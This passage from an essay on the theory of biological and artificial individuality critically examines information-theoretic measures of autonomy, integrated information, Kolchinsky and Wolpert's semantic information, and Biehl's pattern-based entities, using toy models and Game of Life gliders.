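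Doubrovinski's main condition is that a region must pass changes on to its successor. For at least three-quarters of the possible changes to the earlier region, the later region's contents must be enough to work out what the change was. A short program must also be able to locate the later region, which rules out collections of cells picked one at a time wherever the information happens to be. Doubrovinski applies this to a parity rule, under which a cell's next state depends on whether an odd number of the cells that feed it are on. A pattern with sides of $q$ cells splits into four separate individuals by step $q$. Doubrovinski also proves that systems with identical histories can contain different individuals, much as the copier and its two rivals do.

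### Three kinds of individual

*The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) uses these measures to define individuals as groups of variables that carry information from their past into their future. On this definition, an individual needn't have a membrane or reproduce, individuality comes in degrees, and individuals can contain other individuals. Ideally, visitors to another planet could follow a procedure based on the definition to find individuals there, even if they had little idea what life there would be like.

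They distinguish three kinds:

- Organismal individuality is $I(S;S')$. It should be high for organisms that share a lot of information with the environment they are adapted to.
- Colonial individuality is $I(S;S' \mid E)$. They associate it with microbes and other systems that share little information with their environment and regulate themselves by continually interacting with it.
- Environmentally determined individuality is $I(E;S' \mid S)$. One example is a vortex that temperature differences produce in a fluid.

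These kinds are based on a finer division of the information about the system's next state into four parts. Some is unique to the system, some is unique to the environment, some is available from either, and some requires both. In each of the one-bit systems, all the information belongs to a single part. The frozen bit's information is unique to the system, the copier's is available from either bit, and the flipper's requires both. If a bit copied a freshly tossed coin, its information would be unique to the environment. Organismal individuality is the information unique to the system plus the information available from either source, while colonial individuality is the information unique to the system plus the information that requires both. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute how to calculate these parts in general.

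The biological names fit the formulas loosely. In their 2014 preprint, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues associated colonies with a high value of $I(S;S') - I(S;S' \mid E)$, which they expected when individual and environment interact synergistically. But the flipper is as synergistic as a bit can be, and it scores −1. The 2020 version uses $I(S;S' \mid E)$ for colonies instead, which solves this problem but gives a frozen bit the highest colonial score a bit can have.

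Krakauer and colleagues illustrate their measures with a model of two noisy bits. Three parameters determine how strongly the system's next state depends on its own present state, on the environment, and on the combination of the two. As the combined influence grows, colonial individuality replaces organismal individuality. They also find that when the environment has memory, a system that closely follows the environment has high organismal individuality, which they interpret as adaptation.

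This result mostly reflects the environment. In the paper's setting, the environment keeps its value 98% of the time. If the system copies the environment, its organismal individuality is 0.87 bits, its colonial individuality is 0, and its environmental determination is 0.13 bits. If the environment is random, the same three scores are 0, 0 and 1. The system follows the same rule in both cases, so its organismal individuality comes entirely from the environment rarely changing.

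### Searching for the boundary

One can find individuals by comparing the scores of many splits. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* explains that $n$ variables give $2^n - 2$ candidate splits. Ten coins give 1,022, twice the earlier count of 511, because it now matters which group is the system. Krakauer and colleagues suggest starting with a small system and adding variables. If the system's individuality rises and its environmental determination falls, the new variable probably belongs to the individual. If individuality does not rise, the variable belongs to the environment.

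We can try this on the one-bit systems. If the system takes in its environment, nothing is left outside, and both autonomy measures equal 1 bit in all three cases. For the frozen bit, neither measure rises, so the coin stays outside. For the copier, $I(S;S')$ was already 1, so by this measure the environment that controls it stays outside. But $I(S;S' \mid E)$ rises from 0 to 1, so by that measure the environment belongs to the individual. For the flipper, only $I(S;S')$ rises, so only that measure would bring in the coin. Where the boundary falls for the copier and the flipper therefore depends on which measure we use.

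A worse problem is that neither autonomy score ever falls as the system grows, as Krakauer and colleagues show, so no system can outscore the whole world. Adding an unrelated frozen bit to the system raises the score by a full bit, so a cat and a stone together score higher as an individual than the cat alone.

Krakauer and colleagues conclude that finding precise boundaries would require a penalty for size, but they don't specify its form. A fixed penalty per variable wouldn't work. If it is less than 1 bit, adding an unrelated bit that never changes still raises the total. If it is more than 1 bit, every system has a negative total, because a system of $n$ bits can carry at most $n$ bits of information into its future. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* instead requires that an individual predict its future better than any of its parts does,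 and that adding anything to it make the prediction worse. Since additions never lower the raw scores, this requires a measure that corrects for size.

The ranking also depends on the timescale. For example, a single bit might keep its value 99% of the time at each step, while each bit in a group of eight independent bits does so 90% of the time. Over one step, the group carries 4.2 bits into its future and the single bit carries 0.92, but over twenty steps the group carries less than 0.001 bits and the single bit 0.35. In the preprint, Krakauer and colleagues call the choice of timescale critical and hope that the search will show which timescales and variables to use. To do this, the search would need a way to weigh a high score over one step against a lower score over twenty.

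### Integrated information

The cat and the stone get a high joint score because each lasts, although neither does anything for the other. A better measure would count only what the whole does beyond its parts. Balduzzi's *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information* (2011) defines such a measure, excess information, as the information a system generates minus the information its subsystems generate. In the Game of Life, this distinguishes gliders from blank patches of grid, whose cells are redundant.

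Integrated information, which Aguilera and colleagues applied to their three-unit loop, is the best-known measure of this kind. It began as part of a theory of consciousness, and the version that matters here works roughly as follows:

1. Take a group of units and cut it in two, replacing the signals that cross the cut with random noise.
2. Calculate how much this changes what the group's present state implies about its future (and, in the standard theory, its past).
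3. Repeat this for every possible cut, and keep the smallest change as the group's score.

Two frozen bits score 0, because no signal passes between them, so separating them changes nothing. Two bits that swap values at every step score above 0, because each bit's next value comes from the other. The proposal is to draw the boundary around the group with the highest score. This avoids grouping the stone with the cat, since separating them changes neither.

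Because the method replaces signals with noise, it depends on what the parts would do under disturbance as well as on what they did. Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018), in *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit*, prefer it to correlations for this reason. The calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of units grows, but they avoid this problem by studying infinitely large systems, in which they need to track only averages.

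### An agent that merges with its environment

Each unit in their model is at +1 or −1 and tends to line up with the units that influence it. The agent is a region whose units influence one another with strength $J_r$. The environment is a region whose units don't influence one another. Each region influences the other with strength $J_c$. The regions' average states, $m_A$ for the agent and $m_E$ for the environment, then follow

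$$m_A(t+1) = \tanh\!\left(\tfrac12\big(J_r\, m_A(t) + J_c\, m_E(t)\big)\right), \qquad m_E(t+1) = \tanh\!\big(J_c\, m_A(t)\big)$$

where $\tanh$ keeps the averages between −1 and 1. If the influences are weak, both averages settle at zero, with as many units at +1 as at −1. If they are strong, most units end up on the same side. The change happens at a critical point, where $J_r + J_c^2 = 2$.

Aguilera and Di Paolo measure integration by isolating a single unit and calculating how much the averages eventually change. Near the critical point, even a tiny disturbance has large effects, and this score grows without limit. Away from it, the score per unit approaches zero as the system grows. They suggest that living things may therefore have to stay near critical points to remain integrated as they grow.

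The agent alone and the agent together with its environment both have scores that grow in this way. Close to the critical point, their formulas give a simple ratio between the two:

$$\frac{\varphi_A}{\varphi_{AE}} = \frac{J_r}{J_c^2}$$

Here $J_r$ is the agent's direct influence on itself, and $J_c^2$ is its influence on itself through the environment. They add up to 2 at the critical point, so the agent alone scores higher when $J_c$ is below 1, and the agent with its environment scores higher when it is above 1. Aguilera and Di Paolo find that the agent alone scores about twice as high as the combination when $J_c = 0.8$, while the combination scores about two and a half times as high as the agent alone when $J_c = 1.2$.

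A second model divides the agent into a sensor region and a motor region, and lets every region influence itself. The motor also feeds back into the sensor, much as in the three-unit loop described earlier. With weak coupling around the loop, the sensor and motor together are the most integrated group. With strong coupling, the whole loop scores highest near the critical point, and the agent stands out only if the feedback from motor to sensor is strong. Aguilera and Di Paolo use this feedback to represent the agent's ability to adjust how it interacts with its environment, which Barandiaran and colleagues require of agents. But all the coupling strengths in the model are fixed, so nothing in it corresponds to the diver who changes the conditions by jumping.

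These models show that a boundary can follow from how strongly the parts influence one another, without anyone deciding in advance that the agent is the unit. But Aguilera and Di Paolo chose which regions to compare, and they changed the standard measure. They consider only effects on the future, count changes in every unit of the model, and let units outside the candidate group behave normally, whereas the standard theory treats them as noise. They made the last change because the standard assumption artificially shifts the critical point in large systems. Still, the location of the boundary can depend on conventions like these.

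### Are persistence and integration enough?

A frozen bit persists perfectly, and two bits that swap values forever are integrated, but it would be strange to call either an agent. Being large and near a critical point doesn't make a system an agent either. Aguilera and Di Paolo first study a single uniform group of units without an environment, and its integration also grows without limit at the critical point. Physicists use models of this kind for magnets, so by this measure a piece of iron at its critical temperature would be extremely integrated.

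Persistence and integration may not be sufficient for agency, but moderate amounts of each are plausibly necessary, since something that fell apart at once could hardly pursue a goal. The highest scores, however, can count against agency. In the four-state model of *E. coli*, if movement is the system and heading is the environment, the closed cell is the one that ignores its heading, and that cell doesn't climb the gradient. A search for the most closed system would therefore select it over one that finds food. Krakauer and colleagues accept that a system not determined at all by its environment isn't adaptive in any real sense.

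Integration has a similar problem. In Aguilera and Di Paolo's model, the agent stops being the most integrated unit when it interacts strongly with its environment. But we would expect strong interaction from a climber on a rock face or a person feeling their way with a stick. Perhaps the person and the stick do form a single unit, but then we need something other than integration to explain why the goal, such as finding a door, belongs to the person.

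In their preprint, Krakauer and colleagues also require robustness, meaning that an individual should correct errors and preserve itself, as organisms do through homeostasis, but none of their formulas includes this. We could test for it by disturbing a system and seeing whether it recovers. The frozen bit fails because it keeps whatever value we give it. The copier passes, but only because its environment restores it. A cell also depends on its environment, because it needs food to repair itself, so we need a way to separate the cell's contribution to its recovery from its environment's. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's semantic information takes a step towards this by measuring how much worse a system would survive without its information about its environment.

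## Information a system needs in order to keep existing

Some birds hide food in autumn and have to remember in winter where they put it. A bird with the wrong memories would probably starve, whereas a rock would last just as long in a different field. Kolchinsky and Wolpert build a theory of agency on this difference. They break the correlations between a system and its environment, calculate how much worse the system then survives, and call the part of the correlations that affected survival semantic information. Baltieri and colleagues note that this adds a requirement of causal necessity to the autonomy measures.

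Kolchinsky and Wolpert want the meaning of information to depend only on how a system behaves in its environment. This excludes meaning based on goals that a scientist assigns. It also excludes teleosemantics, the view that information gets its meaning from natural selection. For example, a frog snaps at small black spots, and on this view a spot means "fly" because snapping at spots fed the frog's ancestors. Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that teleosemantics doesn't apply to protocells or newly designed organisms, and that it makes meaning depend on the past.

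### Viability

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's usual viability function is negative entropy. If $X_\tau$ is the system's state at time $\tau$, then

$$V = -H(X_\tau)$$

This entropy belongs to a probability distribution, so it describes a large set of possible birds, not one bird. $V$ is high if nearly all of them are in a few states at time $\tau$, and low if they are spread over many states.

Their main reason for using entropy is that there are far more ways to be dead than alive. Let $A$ be the set of states in which a system can maintain itself, and let $|A|$ and $|X|$ be the number of states in $A$ and in total. If $A$ is a very small part of the whole, then approximately

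$$p(X_\tau \in A) \le \frac{\log_2|X| - H(X_\tau)}{\log_2|X| - \log_2|A|}$$

By one estimate, the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* cell outnumber the living ones by about $2^{46{,}000{,}000}$ to one. The cell's probability of being alive is therefore at most about the amount by which its entropy falls below the maximum, divided by 46 million bits. If the entropy is 23 million bits below the maximum, that probability is at most about one half.

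The bound works in only one direction, so a high $V$ does not guarantee that a system has survived. A bird certain to be frozen solid in one exact posture has the highest possible $V$. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also point out that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system could keep a high $V$ while turning into something else.

One alternative they consider is the probability that the system is in $A$, but nobody can list the states in which even a bacterium is alive. Another is the distance from thermal equilibrium, but this may be undefined for a system in contact with both a hot and a cold body, because such a system has no equilibrium. A third is the rate at which probability flows between states, but this has no clear relation to self-maintenance.

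Kolchinsky and Wolpert concede that the scientist chooses the viability function, but suggest that one might eventually derive it from the states that the system and environment tend to settle into. *The Physics of Life* (Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, 2025), which Kolchinsky co-wrote, goes further and describes viability as an emergent property of the dynamics, in contrast to a utility function that someone imposes. But someone still has to choose whether to measure viability by entropy, expected lifetime or the chance of avoiding a death-like state before the dynamics can determine its value.

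### Scrambling

Suppose the system and environment start with joint distribution $p(x_0, y_0)$. Full scrambling replaces this with $p(x_0)\,p(y_0)$, so each keeps its own probabilities but neither carries information about the other. It is as if someone swapped birds among forests at random. The dynamics then run unchanged until time $\tau$. The value of information is the viability lost:

$$\Delta V = V - \hat V = H(\hat X_\tau) - H(X_\tau)$$

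where the hat marks the scrambled case.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate this with three cases:

- Rocks swapped among fields are about as likely to turn to dust within a year as rocks left in place, so $\Delta V$ is close to zero.
- Hurricanes swapped among stretches of warm summer sea are in much the same condition an hour later, so $\Delta V$ is again low, although a hurricane needs a constant supply of energy.
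- Food-caching birds swapped among forests can't find their stores and are more likely to die within a year, so $\Delta V$ is high.

The result for the hurricane depends on which environments we include. If we add winter seas and deserts, hurricanes are strongly correlated with warm water, and scrambling would put many of them where they soon collapse. The same problem arises with snowmen. Suppose cold gardens contain snowmen and warm ones contain puddles. Swapping the contents melts some of the snowmen, so $\Delta V$ is positive, but it would be odd to say that a snowman uses information about the weather. Including only cold gardens avoids this result, but then someone has to decide which environments to include.

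Full scrambling also doesn't show which information mattered. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system that knows which of two places contains food, and also has 1,000 bits of useless information about its environment. To separate the two, they scramble only some of the correlation. A function $\phi$ groups the environment's states, and the system keeps information about the group but not about differences within it:

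$$\hat p^{\phi}(x_0 \mid y_0) = p(x_0 \mid \phi(y_0))$$

The amount of semantic information is the least mutual information that any grouping can preserve while leaving viability at time $\tau$ unchanged. In the example it is 1 bit out of 1,001. More than one grouping may achieve the minimum. If a bird knows of two equally good stores but can reach only one before $\tau$, scrambling its knowledge of the stores does harm only if it affects both.

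### A forager with five locations

Kolchinsky and Wolpert give an example with five locations in a row, one of which contains food, with each location equally likely to be the one. The agent starts in the middle and has correct information about where the food is. It moves toward the food at each step and eats when it is within one location of it. Its satiation starts at 5 and falls by one per step until it eats. If satiation reaches 0, the agent dies.

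The agent starts with $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits about the food. If the food is in location 2, 3 or 4, it is already within reach, so the agent doesn't need to distinguish these three. It needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, near the middle or at the right end, which have probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. The semantic information is therefore

$$\tfrac25\log_2 5 + \tfrac35\log_2\tfrac53 = 1.37 \text{ bits}$$

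The other 0.95 bits don't affect survival. At $\tau = 5$, scrambling everything costs about 22.1 bits of viability.

The 1.37 bits follow from the layout, but most of the 22.1 bits come from the internal entropy of 100 bits that Kolchinsky and Wolpert chose for the dead state to represent the many ways of being dead. The model has only 180 combinations of location, satiation and target, which can account for at most $\log_2 180 = 7.5$ bits of the loss, so at least 14.6 bits come from the chosen entropy.

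They also study an agent that moves away from where it believes the food is. Its information harms it, so $\Delta V$ is about −13.7 bits, but its semantic information is again 1.37 bits. Semantic information therefore measures how much of a system's information affects its survival, whether for better or worse. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about simple controllers. It proves that success at its regulation task requires a minimum amount of information, but also constructs controllers with identical information measures, some of which succeed while others fail.

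### Information gathered along the way

So far, the system has had all its information at the start. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the useful part of this information "stored semantic information". A bacterium following a gradient, however, gathers information as it swims, and they call the useful part of that "observed semantic information".

The test for the observed form leaves the starting distribution alone and scrambles the transfer entropy from environment to system. At each step the system responds as if it couldn't distinguish environments in the same group, while the environment responds to the system as before. Suppose food is in one of two places, and an agent that begins with no information looks for the food, then walks to where it saw it. Under full scrambling, which puts all environments in one group, what the agent sees is unrelated to where the food is, so it finds the food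 only half the time.

Neither form requires separate sensors or effectors. The forager's location, satiation and target are all part of one system, and the calculation doesn't depend on which of them senses or acts. The scrambling could also be applied to the information the environment gets about the system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention an artificial pancreas, which measures a person's blood glucose and delivers insulin. If the person is the system, the device is part of the environment, and the person's survival depends on the information the environment gets about them.

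### The proposal to search for agents

Instead of leaving the split, the timescale and the starting distribution to the scientist, Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose choosing them by maximisation. For a fixed split and timescale, for example, one could find the starting distribution $q$ with the highest value of information:

$$p^\star = \operatorname*{argmax}_{q}\; \Delta V(q)$$

This is the distribution for which the system is "best fit", meaning that it benefits most from the information it has. One could compare ways of dividing the world into system and environment, and timescales, in the same way. They suggest that a system counts as more of an autonomous agent the higher it scores, so this search would find agents automatically. They leave the search for future work, as well as the choice of whether to maximise the value of information, its amount or a ratio of the two.

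Maximising the amount of information would rate the forager and its food-avoiding twin equally, which already counts against it. The value of the information distinguishes them, so we can use that value to test the proposal.

### A search in a world of three variables

Suppose a world contains only food $f$, a memory $s$ and a body $b$. Food and memory are bits that start with the same value, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The memory never changes. The food flips with probability 1/4 at each step, as if it sometimes moved between two places. The body starts at 0, its ordered state. If food and memory match at one step, the body is at 0 at the next. Otherwise the body can fall apart, and it is equally likely to be at 0, 1, 2 or 3.

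Let $q$ be the probability that memory and food matched one step before $\tau$. The body is then at 0 with probability $(1+3q)/4$ and at each of the other values with probability $(1-q)/4$. For $\tau = 1, 2, 3$, $q$ is 1, 3/4 and 5/8, so the body's entropy is 0, 0.99 and 1.30 bits. If we scramble memory and food at the start, $q$ is always 1/2 and the body's entropy is always 1.55 bits. The memory adds 1 bit of entropy in both cases, which cancels when we subtract one entropy from the other.

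There are six ways to divide the three variables into a system and an environment:

| System | Environment | $\Delta V$, $\tau=1$ | $\tau=2$ | $\tau=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| memory, body | food | 1.55 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| food, body | memory | 1.55 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| body | memory, food | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| memory | food, body | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| food | memory, body | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| memory, food | body | 0 | 0 | 0 |

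Most of these results are encouraging. The body with a memory, which we expected to be the agent, has the highest score. If we move the memory outside the system, the score falls to 0, because the body always starts with the value 0 and so has no information to lose. The food alone also scores 0, which fits Kolchinsky and Wolpert's view that a bacterium has semantic information about its surroundings but the surroundings have none about the bacterium.

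But the system made of food and body ties with the expected agent at every timescale, because what happens to the body depends only on whether memory and food match, and matching is symmetric. We think of one bit as memory and the other as food because of the names we gave them. An autonomy measure would break the tie, since the memory carries 1 bit into its next state and the food only 0.19. But it would give the wrong answer for a forgetful animal that drinks from a permanent spring, because there the water stays the same while the memory changes.

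Observed semantic information doesn't break the tie either, because it is 0 for all six splits. Scrambling the food's influence makes each body respond to the food typical for its memory instead of the food actually there, but this doesn't change the proportion of bodies in each state at the next step. The body affects neither the food nor the memory, so there are no later effects. Observed semantic information could be positive in a richer world where the agent looked for food and then moved. In this world, a search finds two equally good agents or none, depending on which form of semantic information we use.

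### Flocks and timescales

Suppose there are two copies of these variables that never interact. Taken as one system, the two memories and two bodies score 3.10 bits at $\tau = 1$, twice the score of either copy alone. A thousand copies would score about 1,549 bits. Maximising $\Delta V$ therefore selects a group of birds over any one of them, even if the birds live in different forests. More splits also tie for the top score, because each copy can contribute its food instead of its memory. With two copies, four of the 62 possible splits tie.

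Doubrovinski notes that without some constraint, the whole configuration of a cellular automaton would trivially count as one individual, and uses interventions to distinguish one pattern from another. Interventions would also work here, since changing one copy's memory affects only that copy's body. We could also subtract the scores of a system's parts, as excess information does. The pair of copies then scores 3.10 − 1.55 − 1.55 = 0, while memory and body together keep their 1.55 bits, because each scores 0 alone. This seems to me the most promising fix, though someone would have to decide which ways of dividing a system to consider. It also leaves the tie between food and memory in place.

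The choice of timescale is less of a problem within a single system. A bird's memories hardly affect whether it survives the next second, and in fifty years it will be dead whatever it remembers. The value of information peaks between these extremes, and the peak is a sensible timescale for studying the bird. In the three-variable world, the value peaks at one step because the food gradually drifts away from its remembered location.

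Comparing systems is harder. Suppose a second agent has food that flips only 1% of the time, and a body that takes just two values when memory and food don't match. It scores 0.81, 0.77 and 0.73 bits over one, two and three steps. The first agent scores higher over one step, but the second scores higher from two steps on. If we compare each at its best timescale, the first ranks higher. The search would need a rule for whether a large short-lived benefit counts for more than a smaller lasting one.

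### Value per bit

One could reply that large systems score well only because they hold more information, so we should divide by the amount they hold. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define such a ratio, the thermodynamic multiplier:

$$\kappa = \frac{\Delta V}{I(X_0;Y_0)}$$

The motivating example is a hamburger that contains a million joules of usable energy and is in one of two places. Finding out which place takes at least $k_BT\ln 2$ of work, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. At room temperature this is about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules. A system that guesses misses the hamburger half the time and loses half a million joules on average, which is far more than the minimum energy needed to find out where it is. For the five-location forager, $\kappa$ is about 9.5.

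The ratio removes the simple advantage of size. One copy of the three-variable agent has 1.55 bits of value for 1 bit of information, and the pair has 3.10 for 2, so both have a ratio of 1.55. This is another tie, so we can't use the ratio to determine that there are two agents instead of one. The system made of food and body also has a ratio of 1.55.

Part of an animal can have a higher ratio than the whole animal when its parts differ. Suppose an animal has two organs, each with its own memory and food, and their ratios at one step are 1.55 and 0.81. If the organs don't interact, the animal's ratio is the average, 1.18. A search for the highest ratio would select only the first organ, although both belong to the same animal.

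A more serious problem arises if the search also covers starting distributions, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose. Let the memory match the food at the start with probability $1/2 + \delta$ instead of always. For small $\delta$ at $\tau = 1$,

$$\Delta V \approx 1.74\,\delta, \qquad I \approx 2.89\,\delta^2, \qquad \kappa \approx \frac{0.6}{\delta}$$

The value shrinks in proportion to $\delta$, but the information shrinks in proportion to $\delta^2$, so the value per bit grows without limit as the memory becomes useless. It is about 61 for a memory that is right 51% of the time, compared with 1.55 for a perfect memory. Maximising value per bit therefore favours systems whose memories hold almost no information.

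Kolchinsky and Wolpert's other ratio, semantic efficiency, is the amount of semantic information divided by the total amount of information. Useless knowledge would lower an animal's score, but the ratio equals 1 for the single agent, the pair, and the system made of food and body. These ratios may be useful for comparing agents we have already identified, but they don't help much in identifying agents.

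### A forager in two dimensions

Later researchers have mostly used the theory to study agents whose boundaries they already knew. In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (2023), Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues simulated a forager that moves across a plane at constant speed and burns fuel at a constant rate. Food appears at random places and decays. The forager turns toward food within a detection radius $R$ and collects any food within a smaller radius $r$. It dies when its fuel runs out.

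They used expected lifetime as the viability function instead of negative entropy. They scrambled information by adding noise to the forager's sensor, so that its heading was off by up to $180\eta$ degrees either way. $\eta$ is 0 when there is no noise and 1 when the direction is random. One sighting gives the forager $\log_2(1/\eta)$ bits about the direction of the food. They tested 200 noise levels and simulated 10,000 lives at each.

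A small amount of noise had little effect on lifetime, but above a critical level, lifetime fell sharply. Geometry explains where this happens. A forager that sets off slightly in the wrong direction still passes close enough to collect the food, unless its error is too large. The critical level is

$$\eta_c = \frac1\pi\arcsin\frac rR$$

If $r$ is half of $R$, the forager can tolerate errors of up to 30 degrees, so $\eta_c$ is 1/6 and the forager needs about 2.6 bits per sighting. Sowinski and colleagues call this point the semantic threshold, and they find that an extra bit extends the forager's lifetime most near it. The threshold did not move when they changed the forager's speed, used other percentiles of lifetime, or replaced straight-line movement with three more random search patterns.

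This is good evidence that the distinction between useful and useless information works in a fairly realistic model, but it relies on a looser definition than the original. Even below the critical noise level, noise shortens the forager's lifetime slightly, because a forager that heads a little off course travels farther. Under Kolchinsky and Wolpert's strict definition, information that makes any difference to viability is semantic. A perfect sensor would then provide infinitely many semantic bits, since specifying an exact direction takes infinitely many. To get a useful threshold, someone has to decide how small a loss of viability to ignore.

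The model also shows how much semantic information depends on scarcity. A forager with a completely random sensor still bumps into food. Its expected lifetime is

$$V(0) = \frac{s_0/\mu}{1 - v/v^*}$$

where $s_0$ is its initial fuel, $\mu$ is the rate at which it burns fuel, $v$ is its speed, and $v^*$ is the speed at which chance encounters supply all the fuel it needs. At half this speed, it lives twice as long as its initial fuel would last. As its speed approaches $v^*$, it becomes practically immortal without any information. If agency is a matter of having a lot of semantic information, the same animal is less of an agent where food is plentiful. This is acceptable for a measure of how much an animal depends on what it knows, but strange for a measure of whether it is an agent.

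### Bacteria, daisies and synthetic cells

*Semantic Information in MC* (2024) applies the theory to a simulated bacterium that swims toward nutrients. The version with the best sensing survived best, and the version that stayed still did worst, apart from one that the simulation killed outright. The results suggested that some of the information the bacterium could gather was irrelevant to its survival. In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026), Maurizio Magarini reported that a chemotactic bacterium doesn't need the most mutual information to survive best, and that its viability is more closely related to transfer entropy. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that transfer entropies predict how well a cell climbs a gradient.

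Other work defines viability differently. *The Physics of Life* describes synthetic cells as a promising way to test the theory in the laboratory. Because these cells aren't yet alive, *A Role for Bottom-Up Synthetic Cells in the Internet of Bio-Nano Things?* replaces survival with their ability to complete tasks that researchers set in advance, such as producing a toxin that kills cancer cells. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) also defines semantic information as what a system needs to achieve its goal or to keep existing. These definitions are reasonable in engineering, but they bring back the externally assigned goals that Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted to avoid.

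*Causal Leverage Density* (2024) removes the viability function, so no one has to define survival. It scrambles information and measures how much the future path of the whole system changes, regardless of how the change affects any part. In the three-variable world, this would show that the match between memory and food affects the future, but not which variables benefit from it.

### Has anyone carried out the search?

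None of these studies searches over splits for the one with the most semantic information, and the proposal appears to be untested. Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank (2024) came close in *Exo-Daisy World*, which shows what a test might involve. They modeled a planet where black daisies absorb sunlight and white daisies reflect it, which keeps the temperature within the range that daisies can tolerate. The model has four variables: the area each kind of daisy covers, the planet's temperature and the star's brightness. They counted 14 ways to divide these into an agent and an environment, then chose the daisies as the agent because this was the most natural division and fitted the hypothesis that life regulates its planet.

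Comparing 14 ways to split a system into agent and environment is difficult because the full theory requires a causal analysis of every possible intervention that scrambles the correlations between the two. The daisy study describes this analysis as infeasible for all but the smallest systems. It left out the interventions and examined how the correlation between daisies and planet changed as the star grew brighter. Its results therefore describe how life and its environment are correlated, but don't test which correlations the daisies need. They also don't show whether another split, such as one that included temperature in the agent, would have scored higher.

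Researchers have compared candidate agents by other criteria. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* searches for divisions that make the large-scale dynamics as simple as possible, and *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit* (2018) compares an agent with the combination of agent and environment. Neither measures how much a system needs its information to survive. LuValle and colleagues still have the experimenter specify the boundary, the scale and the length of time. They propose that future work test whether results hold across several plausible boundaries. This is more modest than finding the single best split and probably more realistic, though someone still has to decide which boundaries are plausible.

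Even a completed search would cover only fixed sets of variables, because Kolchinsky and Wolpert assume that the split between system and environment stays the same from the start until time $\tau$. They suggest that future work on growing systems could allow it to change. Until then, a search over individual atoms would have trouble with a growing tree, just as a Markov blanket with fixed particles has trouble with an animal that replaces its molecules.

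## Agents as patterns that move through the variables

A Markov blanket made of fixed variables loses track of a grasshopper when it hops. The glider in Conway's Game of Life raises the same difficulty in a world so simple that we can follow every cell. Each cell of the grid is on or off and has eight neighbours. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. In every other case the cell is off at the next step. A glider goes through these four steps, with # for cells that are on:

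```
time 0     time 1     time 2     time 3     time 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At time 4 the glider has its original shape again, one cell further down and to the right. Only one of the five original cells is still on, and at time 8 none of them is. So the glider isn't any fixed set of cells. The set of all cells along its path is mostly empty grid at any moment, and a collision would have changed that path or broken the glider up. Organisms pose the same problem, though they change more slowly, as they grow and replace their molecules.

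### Patterns and entity-sets

Biehl describes a world as a collection of variables, one for each place at each time. A history of the world gives a value to every variable. A spatiotemporal pattern, written $x_A$, gives values only to the variables in some set $A$, which can include different places at different times. The glider's path is one such pattern. An entity-set specifies which patterns count as things in that world.

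He sets three conditions on this choice. Entities must be able to extend over several places and times, to move from some degrees of freedom to others, and to exist in some histories but not others. A fixed set of variables fails the last two because it is the same set in every history.

One could instead pick out objects at each moment and match them up from one moment to the next. This works until two gliders collide and one comes out, since the separate snapshots don't show whether it is one of the original two. Biehl finds this gap in existing filters for detecting gliders and in Friston's account of Markov blankets. Treating a whole path as the object removes the need for matching, but we still need a rule for which paths count as objects.

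### Parts that make one another more probable

Biehl's rule is that every part of an entity should make the other parts more probable. He calls the measure complete local integration:

$$\iota(x_A) = \min_{\pi}\; \log_2 \frac{p(x_A)}{\prod_{b\in\pi} p(x_b)}$$

Here $\pi$ is a way of dividing the pattern into two or more parts $b$, and the minimum is over all such divisions. A pattern is an entity if its score is above zero.

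The smallest case has two variables, such as a single bit at two successive times. Suppose the bit is equally likely to start as 0 or 1 and keeps its value 90% of the time. There is only one way to divide each pattern, so

$$\iota(1,1) = \log_2\frac{0.45}{0.5\times0.5} = 0.85, \qquad \iota(1,0) = \log_2\frac{0.05}{0.5\times0.5} = -2.32$$

The bit staying on is an entity, but the bit switching off isn't, although both patterns cover the same two variables. Biehl's measure scores each pattern separately, whereas mutual information gives one value for the pair of variables. That value is 0.53 bits here, which is the average of the four patterns' scores, weighted by their probabilities.

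Taking the minimum solves the problem of the cat and the stone, whose joint autonomy score was higher than the cat's alone. Suppose two independent bits never change, and both are 1 at two successive times. Each bit's pattern scores 1 bit. The joint pattern has probability 1/4, and splitting it into the two bits' patterns gives $\log_2\frac{1/4}{1/2\times1/2} = 0$, so the minimum is 0 and the pair isn't an entity.

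Biehl relates integration to the fact that partial organisms are much rarer than whole ones. He doesn't treat it as enough for agency, since soap bubbles are integrated too. Integration also takes a lot of computation to measure, because even a pattern of ten values can be divided into parts in 115,974 ways. Like the autonomy measures, it depends on the starting probabilities as well as the law.

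### How can a pattern act?

People usually distinguish what an individual makes happen from what happens to it. Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, point out that this seems to leave no room for action in a world like the Game of Life. The rule already determines every cell at the next step, so a glider can't make anything happen that the rule wouldn't produce. A random rule determines the probabilities instead, which still leaves the glider no room to act. A pattern also includes its own future, so specifying the glider's whole path leaves it no options.

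Their solution starts from the observation that people don't call an event an action if they understand it well enough to predict it, as with a sunrise. They define actions as events that nothing in the surroundings could predict. An entity acts at time $t$ if another entity exists in some other possible history such that

1. both entities occupy the same variables at time $t$,
2. everything else in the world is the same at time $t$ in both histories, and
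3. the entities differ at time $t+1$.

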